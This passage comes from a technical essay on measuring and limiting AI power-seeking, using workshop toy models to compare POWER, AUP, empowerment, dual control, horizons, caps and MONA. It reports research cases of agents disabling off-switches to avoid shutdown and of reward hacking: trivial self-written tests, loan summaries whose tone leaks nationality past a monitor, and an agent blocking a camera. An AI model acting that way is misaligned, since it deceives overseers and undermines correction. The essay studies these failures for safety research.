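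POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

or 0.588 when γ is 0.9.

At a fork leading to all three states, an agent seeks more POWER by heading for the third than by heading for the second, and it seeks the least by switching off. This comparison only ranks the available acts against each other, so one act can count as seeking more POWER than another even if both leave the agent with less than it had at the fork.

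### POWER in the two workshops

Workshop B has two states, with wire and without. From either state, the agent can move to the other or stay put at the next step, and can then remain where it is. Both states therefore have a POWER of 2/3, so fetching wire doesn't change the agent's POWER. This is the result the manager wants, and it doesn't depend on choosing even-numbered deadlines.

In Workshop A, building a second machine lowers a very patient agent's POWER. POWER is defined for a finite number of states, so suppose there is room for only nine machines. An agent with one machine can settle at any capacity from one to nine. After building a second, it can settle only at capacities from two to nine, because machines never wear out and nobody can remove them. When γ is close to 1, POWER is the average of the largest of nine random rewards before the second machine is built, and of the largest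 of eight afterward.

| Machines | Capacities at which the agent can settle | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.50 |

With these random goals, each new machine lowers POWER at every discount factor. An agent with a full workshop has no more POWER than one that is switched off.

The problem is the choice of goals and how the example describes its states. Random rewards for states include the goal of having exactly one machine forever, weighted equally with the goal of having nine. They don't reward making clips, because making one doesn't change the workshop's state. If the designer had used a distribution of goals that reward output, building would have raised POWER, and so would fetching wire.

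Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the off state has the most POWER. Their theorems address this by considering every way of swapping rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of all the options at another, and perhaps more, it has the greater POWER under at least as many of the swapped distributions as the other state does. But this result is about whole families of distributions, and a designer who wants to penalize a particular act still has to pick a single distribution.

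### What the theorems leave unproved

Seeking POWER isn't always the best plan, even with random goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to one with a POWER of 2/3. The lower-POWER route is still optimal for two thirds of the goals. The higher-POWER route keeps one more final state open but is a detour for an agent that doesn't want that state.

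Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three further objections. He argues that power could help agents reach their goals without their pursuing it, and that they could pursue it without going far enough to disempower humanity for good. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, the theorems mostly concern whether agents avoid shutdown and put themselves in a good position to reach their goals, which an agent trying to save the whales would also do.

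In his second objection, which bears directly on measurement, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave but within which it can move between any two states in one step. The states might be harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If there are nine of them and the agent can remain in any one, its POWER in Dreamland is 0.9, well above the 2/3 of the best state in the earlier example. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems must then either accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which means that counting states was never a good guide to what agents want.

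The second reply is surely right for anyone who wants to use POWER to define expansion, but it requires someone to decide which differences between states matter before the calculation starts. Without that decision, having more daydreams to choose from counts as an expansion.

Thorstad's last objection concerns swapping rewards. Someone who prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her has a counterpart with those two values swapped. It doesn't follow that she could easily have become that counterpart, and listing more crimes doesn't make a criminal character more likely. The same may hold for an AI system that learned its values from reasonably good training. This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting swapped goals. It is a weaker objection to POWER as a measure, because an agent may be able to do things it would never want to do.

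*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extended the theorems beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures that designers can direct toward different targets. The extension answers the objection that real systems are never optimal, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's question of how likely training is to produce a system with each target.

### Options that no measure can rank

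Comparing the options themselves might avoid the need to choose goals. Tarsney examines several ways to compare them. In the simplest, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. As before, an option is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes.

In the ten-step month in Workshop A, this relation can't rank building first against waiting, because neither set of options contains the other. Building first makes a total of exactly one clip impossible, and waiting makes a total of 30 impossible.

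Looser relations, which allow us to relabel the outcomes before comparing, can rank more pairs. Tarsney proves that no relation can rank all of them and still predict which situation an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten possible outcomes, it works like this:

1. In the first situation, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
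2. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that its favourite has a probability of 3/12 and the rest have 1/12 each.
3. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and nine worth 1, gets 1 in the first situation and 11/12 in the second.
4. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, gets 1/9 in the first situation and 1/4 in the second.

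The first agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, and the second wants the power to bring about a triumph. Which situation is more powerful depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't determine that if we don't know what goals agents have. A formula such as POWER can give every state a number only because it assumes a distribution of goals, which specifies how common each kind of agent is.

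The difficulty shrinks as power becomes extreme. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every option available in any other situation, and Tarsney points out that coming close to this would be nearly as attractive. So his result doesn't change the verdict on taking over the planet. It applies to the modest cases, where a workshop gives up some possibilities to gain others, and these are the cases where a manager would need a ruling.

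### Preserving the ability to reach other goals

AUP also considers goals beyond the agent's own, but for a different reason. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues wanted to protect designers who had written the wrong reward. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before anyone notices the mistake, correcting its reward won't bring the equipment back. The designers can't tell the robot to preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, because they haven't managed to write that goal down. But breaking equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the right one.

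They therefore gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals and subtracted this penalty from its reward:

λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s,∅).

Qᵢ is the action value for auxiliary goal i, and both sums run over the whole set. With a single auxiliary goal, this is Turner's equation 1.

The method is meant to prevent damage, but it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because designers must also remain able to make the correction. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid being switched off becomes better able to reach almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide.

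The experiments used the same five small grids on which Turner compared baselines. In each grid, the agent could earn a reward of 1, usually by reaching a goal square. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers deducted a hidden penalty of 2 from its score. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner for good, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions that contained no information about the reward or the side effects.

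An ordinary learner pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. The full AUP agent planned nine steps ahead and passed all five grids. A version that penalized only losses failed on the off-switch, as the argument about hiding predicts. Five random goals were enough for good results, which Turner and colleagues took as evidence that abilities to reach different goals tend to rise and fall together.

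Only the off-switch grid tested whether an agent would refrain from gaining ability. The other grids tested whether it would damage things, interfere with events or undo its own work. None contained anything like a second machine, which would have helped with the task without harming anyone.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later reported larger tests in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent was rewarded for creating grey cells or removing red ones, but not for leaving green patterns alone. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns.

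Random rewards for each state would have been far too hard to learn in a game with billions of states. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
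|---|---:|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Surprisingly, one more or less meaningless goal helped, and in most tasks it did so without reducing the reward. Turner and colleagues suggested that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to reach, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the loss. They also wondered whether the penalty acted as a shaping reward, since the AUP agent learned faster than the other agent once the penalty began. Using four or eight auxiliary goals didn't bring the improvement they had expected based on the earlier grids. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

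These results make a good case for AUP as a way to reduce damage. They provide little evidence that it can distinguish using an ability from expanding it, and the workshops suggest that it can't. Suppose the agent's goal is to make clips, the only auxiliary goal is to make hooks, and wire and machines are equally useful for both. Fetching wire makes hooks easier to get and incurs a penalty of 0.11λ. Bending the wire into a clip makes hooks harder to get again and adds a penalty of 0.10λ. In Workshop A, making clips has no penalty, and building each of the eight extra machines has a penalty of 0.11λ, the same as fetching wire.

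The agent stops fetching wire once λ passes 4.48, but at that point it would still build all eight extra machines. It gives up the eighth at λ = 9 and the first only at λ = 72. The SafeLife version of the penalty omits the divisor, which narrows the gap, but the order is still wrong because the agent gives up wire at λ = 1 and the first extra machine at λ = 2.07. If the machines could make only clips, neither version would penalize them.

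In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner wrote that he had found a way to reduce an agent's impact, AUP, but had not found a way to reliably prevent the agent from seeking power.

### Influence without goals, and other people's power

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later states, without reference to any goal. It is the largest amount of information that the actions can carry about those states. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. An agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no choices to pick one of them.

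Suppose the state includes the number of finished clips. In Workshop B, an agent can reach three different states in two steps whether it starts with wire or without, so fetching wire doesn't change its empowerment. In Workshop A, an agent can reach seven states in two steps with either one machine or two. The second machine lets it make four clips instead of two, but doesn't increase the number of possible results. Over three steps, the second machine raises the count from 14 to 15. Empowerment therefore gives the manager's answer for wire but captures almost none of the gain from the second machine.

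Turner and colleagues object that measuring empowerment requires someone to choose the number of steps, and that in some environments the result keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. *Conservative Agency* adds that empowerment depends too much on how a designer encodes the agent's actions.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back in and measure the power of people instead of the agent. Each possible goal is an event that a person might want to bring about. For every goal g, they estimate the probability V(g) that the person would succeed, allowing for mistakes, habits and what other people are likely to do. The person's power in bits is

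log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where a value of ζ (zeta) above 1 gives more weight to reliable success. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain results has one bit of power. Someone who can pursue any of four goals, each with an even chance of success, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

They propose that an AI agent should work to increase this quantity, with extra weight on people who have little of it. In a small test, a robot shared a grid with a person who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

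This puts the line in a different place. If a new machine would give its owner eight products to choose from instead of four, the owner's power would rise from two bits to three, so the agent should build the machine. The agent is judged by whether people end up able to do more, and its own growth doesn't count against it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such an agent might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might also disable a button that would destroy it, if it expected to be useful to people later.

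One agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, defines a player's POWER as the best result the player could expect, averaged over possible goals, while the other players' strategies stay fixed. But when the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when everyone is already playing as well as possible against the others. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. If neither player makes mistakes, any POWER one gains, the other loses.

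Outside such games, an agent can do harm without gaining anything, as in Krakovna's example of the escaped virus. A rule against gaining POWER would not stop the workshop from dumping its waste in a neighbour's yard. AUP would penalize the dumping only if the state of the yard affected the agent's ability to reach one of its auxiliary goals.

Measures of an agent's own ability may also miss ability that the agent places in something it has built. Armstrong (2020) pointed out this problem for AUP and similar penalties in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. Averaging over more goals doesn't solve it, because the measure still has to specify whose ability it counts.

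## Limited search and learning

V* and POWER both measure what an agent could achieve with the best possible plan, even if the agent could never find that plan. In the June 2020 talk that prompted Miles's question, Turner, appearing as TurnTrout, imagined a prisoner whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. The soldiers are all looking at the prisoner, and human brains aren't secure systems, so seeing some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate them. A perfect planner would make those twitches and then pursue its goal. The prisoner's average V* is therefore still high, although nobody would call the prisoner powerful.

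Some readers doubted that such twitches exist, but the point doesn't depend on them. In a plainer example from Turner and colleagues, some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

### Ability relative to an algorithm

Turner's remedy was to replace the perfect planner with a fixed learning algorithm, for example one of about human intelligence. The algorithm takes a history of observations and a goal, and returns a policy. Write A for the algorithm, h for the history, s for the present state and R for the goal. Its ability is then

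Ability(A, h) = E[V(s) under the policy A(h, R)],

where V is the discounted reward that this policy actually collects, and E is the average over goals. A human-level algorithm would not find the twitches from anything the prisoner has seen, so its ability is low for nearly every goal. If someone slipped the prisoner a note describing them, the history would change and the ability would jump, while V* stayed the same.

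This lets a real agent gain ability by discovering a plan. Suppose the agent in Workshop A doesn't know it can build machines. It makes one clip per step forever, so its ability to get clips is 10. When it learns that it can build machines, its ability rises to 38.74, which was already the value of V* before the discovery.

Turner and colleagues work through a similar case with many goals. An agent can go left, where half of its actions lead to one final state and half to another, or right, where there are three final states. Two of the states on the right can each be reached by only one particular action out of 10^(10^10), and every other action leads to the third. Suppose the agent is very patient and each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1. While the agent acts at random, it gets 1/2 on average. Once it can reach the three states that are easy to find, it gets the best of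 their rewards, which is 3/4 on average. If it ever learned to reach all five, it would average 5/6.

At the middle stage, going left gives the agent more ability (2/3) than going right (1/2). For a perfect planner, going right gives more (3/4 against 2/3). Whether a step moves towards power or away from it therefore depends on whose search we assume. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that if an agent always comes within ε of the best result, the two measures can rank a pair of states differently only when the states' POWER differs by ε or less.

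### Who fixes the algorithm

Filan objected after the talk that many agents don't take a goal as an input. For example, a learning algorithm produces a system that plays an Atari game, and it isn't obvious how to give that system a different goal and see what it does. Turner agreed that this would matter to anyone who wanted to build the measure into a machine, but defended the idea as a conceptual tool.

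Ben Pace, another member of the audience, thought that much depended on the notion of an attainable policy. He didn't know how to say which solutions a human could find, let alone which ones an AI could. Turner suggested giving the algorithm only a limited history, or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet.

The answer makes a large difference in Workshop A. Suppose the algorithm looks a fixed number of steps ahead, picks the plan that yields the most discounted clips in those steps, takes the first step, and then searches again. The table gives the total it would collect over the whole future.

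| Steps searched | Machines it ends up with, starting from one | Ability with one machine | Ability with two machines | Rise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 24.3 | 27 | 11% |
| 22 | 9 | 38.74 | 43.05 | 11% |

In Workshop B, two steps of search are enough to find the best plan, so fetching wire raises ability by 11 percent in every row. With two steps, the measure clearly distinguishes the second machine from the wire, which V* could not do. With three steps the difference vanishes, because the algorithm would now build that machine by itself. Each unrewarded step of a plan it already follows raises its ability by 11 percent, just as with V*. The measure therefore picks out machines that the agent would not have thought of building. The factory owner is worried about an agent that builds on its own initiative, and the measure does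 not single out the machines such an agent builds.

A designer could avoid this by keeping the yardstick weaker than the agent, but a human-level yardstick would miss any gain that only a smarter agent could use, such as a position from which the twitches would work. One reader of TurnTrout's talk considered the opposite approach, in which the agent predicts its own performance. If it stepped towards a button that would make it omnipotent, it would expect to take the remaining steps too, so a penalty on ability would be large for the first step. But if that step also led to its ordinary goal, the agent might expect the penalty to hold it back later, and so predict little gain in ability from the step.

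Thinking is the hardest case. Suppose Workshop A has a manual about machines, which the agent needs one step to read. If we judge the agent by the policy it would follow without learning anything more, reading raises its ability from 10 to 38.74. If we instead let its algorithm run, learning included, its ability is already 0.9 × 38.74 = 34.87, because it will read the manual next, and reading raises that ability by the familiar 11 percent. An hour of thought can replace the manual in this example. Thinking expands what the agent could do with the plans it has, and it exercises the ability to find plans, which the agent already had.

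### Acts that steer and probe

Control engineers met the same mixture in machines that have to learn about a system while running it. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes it as combining trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state. A single input can do both. For example, a driver who brakes gently on a wet road slows the car and learns how slippery the road is.

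In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) split the expected cost of an input into three terms. The deterministic term is the cost of the input and of the path it is expected to produce. The caution term covers uncertainty that the input can't reduce but can make more or less costly. The probing term covers uncertainty that the agent will still have when it makes later decisions, but that the input may be able to reduce.

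In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, a controller has two steps in which to hold a quantity near zero while a constant force pushes it away. The strength of the input's effect is uncertain. A larger input makes the result more uncertain, so the caution term rises, but it also allows a more accurate estimate of the strength, so the probing term falls. In one case, treating the best estimate as certain gave an input of 2.53, while minimizing the sum of the three terms gave 1.33. They ran 10,000 simulations for each candidate input and found that the best was 1.63.

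Another case shows why probing can be necessary. The controller's best guess was that its input had no effect, though the effect might be strong in either direction. Four methods, including the one that treated the best guess as correct, set the input to zero, at an expected cost of 24.1. The method with a probing term set the input to 2.40 and reduced the expected cost to 18.7, fairly close to the lowest possible cost of 17.6. In several of the other cases, simpler methods did as well or better. The three terms also come from an approximation around an assumed future path, so their sizes depend partly on which path the designer assumes.

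### Where estimation and control come apart

The mixture disappears in one important class of problems, where the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the error and of the input. The best controller then estimates the state as well as it can and acts as if the estimate were exact. Engineers can therefore design the estimator and the control rule separately, a result known as the separation principle.

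Suppose a trolley is about 10 metres along a track, give or take 2. Moving it 3 metres puts it at about 13, still give or take 2, because the input changes the position and the estimate by the same known amount. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains the result by showing that the known input cancels from the estimation error. The controller therefore learns about the trolley from its sensors at the same rate whatever input it chooses.

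The proof is harder than the trolley example suggests. In *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) found that early treatments often assumed the crucial step, that the size of the estimation error doesn't depend on the control. In continuous time, a proof must first rule out that a nonlinear controller could extract more information from the data. The usual version with discrete time steps doesn't have this difficulty.

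In such a problem, no act expands the agent's knowledge more than any other, so a ban on acting in order to learn would not worsen its performance. The conflict between steering and learning returns with a small change to the problem. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lets the input affect the measurement as well as the state. At the second-to-last step, the quantity to minimize is still the sum of a steering term and an estimation-error term, but the same input appears in both. In some settings, the best input for steering exactly cancels the signal, so the controller learns nothing from that measurement, and nearby inputs on either side give a lower total.

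### One pull of an unknown arm

The smallest example of the mixture is a choice between two slot machines, or arms. The known arm gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The other gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds, and one pull reveals which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that only pulls the known arm earns a total discounted reward of 6.

Suppose the agent tries the second arm. If it gives 1, the agent stays with it and gets 10 in total. If it gives 0, the agent returns to the known arm and gets 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The average is 7.7, so trying is better by 1.7.

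We can divide this advantage into parts by imagining two changes to the rules. In the first, the agent never finds out which type the second arm is. In the second, someone tells it the type after the first step, whichever arm it pulled.

| First pull | Type stays hidden | Type revealed after one step |
|---|---:|---:|
| known arm | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| second arm | 5.9 | 7.7 |

In either column, pulling the second arm reduces reward by 0.1, the difference between 0.6 and an average reward of 0.5. In either row, the information adds 1.8. A single pull both uses the arm and gives the agent information about it, but the two effects add up exactly.

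This division is more robust than one based on immediate reward alone, because potential-based shaping would shift all four totals equally and leave the 0.1 and the 1.8 unchanged. The baseline still matters. An agent that pulls the known arm now could try the other one at the next step, and that plan is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.7 = 7.53. Compared with that plan, learning now is worth only 0.27 more.

Both figures measure how much one pull reduces the loss from not knowing the type. An agent that knew the type from the start would get 8 on average. An agent that can never learn it gets 6, a loss of 2, and one that can still try the arm gets 7.7, a loss of 0.3. One pull removes either loss from the next step onward, so discounting reduces the gains to 1.8 and 0.27. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, proved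 a general result of this kind for a system with one unknown number. The system's output is that number times the input, plus noise. Under mild conditions, the expected future cost splits in exactly one way into the average cost under full knowledge and a remainder. The current input can't change the expected value of the first part, so the whole incentive to explore is in the remainder.

V* is a worse measure of what the agent has learned. A pull that gives 1 raises V* from 7.7 to 10, and a pull that gives 0 lowers it to 6, although the agent learns the same amount either way.

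An order not to act for the sake of learning has a definite meaning here, which is that the agent must choose as if the results would stay hidden. The agent would always pull the known arm and collect 6. It would lose 1.7 but keep working, whereas the ban on gaining ability stopped all work in Workshop B. The order doesn't prevent learning as a side effect. If the known arm gave only 0.4, the agent would pull the unknown arm for its average reward of 0.5 and learn the type anyway. The order would also be useless for curing cancer, where there is no known arm.

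### The Gittins index

John Gittins, a British applied probabilist, showed that the best policy for an agent with many unknown arms is to compute one number for each arm, now called its Gittins index, and always pull the arm with the highest index. The agent therefore doesn't need a plan that covers every combination of results. The result assumes that rewards are discounted, as they are here, and that an arm changes only when the agent pulls it.

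An arm's index is the fixed payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment for ever and trying the arm first, with the option of switching to the payment later. Call the payment g. For the unknown arm above,

10g = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10g,

which gives g = 0.91. The average reward of the arm is only 0.5, so the chance to learn adds 0.41 per step. At γ = 0.99 the index would be 0.99, and for an agent that cared only about the present it would be 0.5. Once the agent has seen a result, the index is simply 1 or 0, and the premium for learning is gone. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives a controller with a similar pattern. It adds random variation to its input while data are scarce, then stops and trusts its estimates.

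The index includes the value of exploration, but it doesn't distinguish knowledge from other investments. If we treat Workshop B as an arm, its index without wire is 0.47, although the next step gives no reward. All of that value comes from the wire, because there is nothing to learn. The test with hidden results would detect this, since hiding information from an agent that already knows everything changes nothing. But the test would find no value of information in Workshop A either, so it can't distinguish a machine from a piece of wire.

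The addition in the table also depends on the second arm remaining available. If its owner will take it away unless the agent pulls it in the first step, an agent that pulls the known arm gets 6 whether or not it learns the second arm's type, since it can no longer use that information. Information is then worth 0 in the first row and still 1.8 in the second. Pulling the second arm keeps it available and reveals its type. Neither benefit is worth anything without the other, so the figures don't determine how to divide the 1.8 between them. The values of an act's parts add up as they do in the table when the act's only lasting effect is on what the agent knows. When the act also changes what the agent can do with that knowledge, one can still calculate its total value, but the division depends on which part one counts first.

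## Short horizons, capacity caps and task-sized means

Designers who can't find a line in the agent's goal can impose one from outside. They can give the agent a short horizon, cap something it might accumulate, or allow it only the means its task requires. With the right setting, each method gives the factory manager's answer in both workshops, but someone has to choose that setting using knowledge the goal doesn't contain.

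### Impatient agents

An agent with γ = 0 is the greedy agent that Shah described, which never builds in Workshop A and has no reason to fetch wire in Workshop B. Fetching is better than waiting at any γ above 0, but the first extra machine is worth building only when γ exceeds 0.5. A slightly more patient agent, with γ = 0.4, therefore keeps one machine in Workshop A and continues to fetch and bend wire in Workshop B, as the manager wanted.

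This depends on how good the machines are. If one machine added nine clips per step instead of one, the agent would build it at any γ above 0.1, so impatience is least effective at preventing the largest expansions. Impatience also discourages upkeep. Suppose again that the agent's only machine will break at the end of this step unless the agent spends the step oiling it. The agent oils it at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.4 it makes one last clip and lets the machine break, because that plan is worth 1.27 and oiling is worth 0.67.

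Even a completely impatient agent is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe, as Hubinger pointed out about equation 3. The length of a step also matters. If each step in Workshop A lasted as long as three do now, a greedy agent would use its first step to build a machine and then run both machines twice, because this yields four clips instead of three.

### Foresight from an overseer

A greedy agent can still do long jobs if somebody else supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea under the name myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Shah was the senior author. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

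r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The sum has the same form as Q*, with the overseer's estimate in place of γE[V*(s′)].

The agent works in Workshop B if the overseer gives any approval for fetching wire, and it keeps to one machine in Workshop A if the overseer gives none for building. But an overseer who only makes honest forecasts will not make this distinction. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent acts optimally if r_A is the true value of what follows, which in Workshop A means building eight extra machines.

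They also proved that if r_A is the value of what follows under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an overseer would never build a machine but can see that two make twice as many clips as one. The overseer estimates that building is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and making a clip is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the agent builds. By the same comparison, it keeps building until it has nine machines. To stop it, the overseer has to withhold approval for building machines despite knowing that they would help.

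Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks where an early action sets up a later payoff. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives early actions credit for later rewards.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program then returned the input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA received less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on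 tests it had never seen.

In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70 percent of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. With 1 point for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this limit, while the ordinary agent exceeded it by describing English applicants more gloomily than Welsh ones, so that the tone of the summary revealed the nationality.

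The third experiment comes closest to the workshops. An agent on a four-by-four grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but its designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data for neural-network agents, reward hacking occurred in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time.

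Blocking the camera and walking round a box to push it towards the hole both earn nothing immediately but make a later reward possible. The MONA agent learned to walk round the box but not to block the camera because the researchers had calculated its approval from a policy that did the job as intended. In doing so, they built the distinction between the two actions into the approval.

Real overseers will not have such a policy to consult. When Heath trained a model to give the approval instead, the best run had no hacking but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time. These were short pilot runs, and an agent that fails at most things has little opportunity to cheat. Judging by results causes a different problem. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, and the agent again learned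 to signal nationality through its tone.

An agent trained with MONA also misses plans that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players until they saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would not have approved it in advance. The same limit applies to the clever new paperclip machine that Turner's reader had in mind.

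Researchers also disagree about whether borrowed foresight makes an agent safer. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), defended agents whose goal concerns only their next output. For example, an agent might try to give the answer a person would give after consulting many copies of themselves. Yudkowsky objected that designing a machine to have particular effects over hours or days requires foresight, whatever kind of system does it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, took this to mean that the foresight had moved into the process the agent imitates, which would then be either dangerous or too weak. Hubinger agreed that the agent would reason about distant consequences, but he cared about whether it would have a motive to deceive people, and thought it would not if it imitated something honest.

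Hubinger's reply is reasonable where deception is the concern. But it doesn't help us distinguish using an ability from gaining one, since an honest adviser may well recommend a second machine.

### A ceiling on capacity

Turner's example of a walker who may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet above sea level suggests a different kind of rule, a ceiling. A penalty like equation 5 counts every uphill step, so a long walk over rolling ground adds up to a large penalty even if it ends where it began. A ceiling limits only how high the walker goes, so they can plan as far ahead as they like and climb the same small hill every day.

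In Workshop A, the obvious quantity to limit is the number of machines, k. Suppose the agent may not build when k is already 1 but is otherwise free to plan with γ = 0.9. It then makes one clip per step, which is worth 10 instead of 38.74, a loss of 28.74. The loss falls to 20.74 with a cap of two machines, 5.94 with five and zero with nine. The same rule doesn't reduce the value in Workshop B, which has no machines, so the agent there fetches and bends at full speed.

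A cap can also treat the same act differently in different circumstances. Suppose a machine wears out after making four clips. An agent with a cap of one makes four clips, builds a replacement and starts again, which is worth 8.40. An agent that may never build makes four clips, worth 3.44, and then has to stop. Building takes one step and earns nothing at once whether k is 0 or 1. At 0 it is upkeep, and at 1 it is expansion. (Whether a better replacement still counts as upkeep is harder to settle, and accountants have rules for it.)

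The rule should forbid building when k is 1 or more. If it instead required k to stay at 1, the agent would again have a reason to smash a neighbour's gift.

The main difficulty is choosing what to cap. Suppose the agent can also spend a step tuning its machine, which permanently adds one clip per step to its output. If only the number of machines is capped, the agent tunes its machine eight times and gets the full 38.74. A cap on clips per step would prevent this, but the agent could still pay a neighbour to make clips next door. Shah's questions about overtime and propaganda raise the same difficulty, because both are ways to get more clips without adding machines.

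Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar practice for agents that manage a data centre's workload. The designers define a safe envelope and let the agent act freely within it. They note that this is hard in the wider world, where there are usually many ways to bring about any outcome. For a goal such as curing cancer, a designer could cap laboratory space or computing power, but not the agent's understanding of tumours, because the job requires it.

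### What the task needs

Another rule forbids the agent to acquire any extra ability if the task would have gone as well without it. Azarm and colleagues used a similar standard in their tests of language models operating a computer. The rule forbids the idle paperclip conglomerate in Turner's three plans, because the owner would have made the same ten clips a day without it. It permits the agent in Workshop B to fetch wire, because there would be no clips otherwise.

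In Workshop A, the answer depends on the size of the order. An agent that first builds m machines and then makes clips for the rest of a ten-step month produces (1 + m)(10 − m) clips.

| Clips ordered for the month | Extra machines the task needs |
|---:|---:|
| up to 10 | 0 |
| 11 to 18 | 1 |
| 19 to 24 | 2 |
| 25 to 28 | 3 |
| 29 or 30 | 4 |

Unlike a cap, this test doesn't require the owner to list the forms that extra ability might take. If the order is for ten clips, then tuning the machine, hiring a neighbour and buying a factory are all unnecessary. But the test doesn't limit how much ability a large task may justify. It would allow the agent to take over the world's steel industry if an order could be filled no other way.

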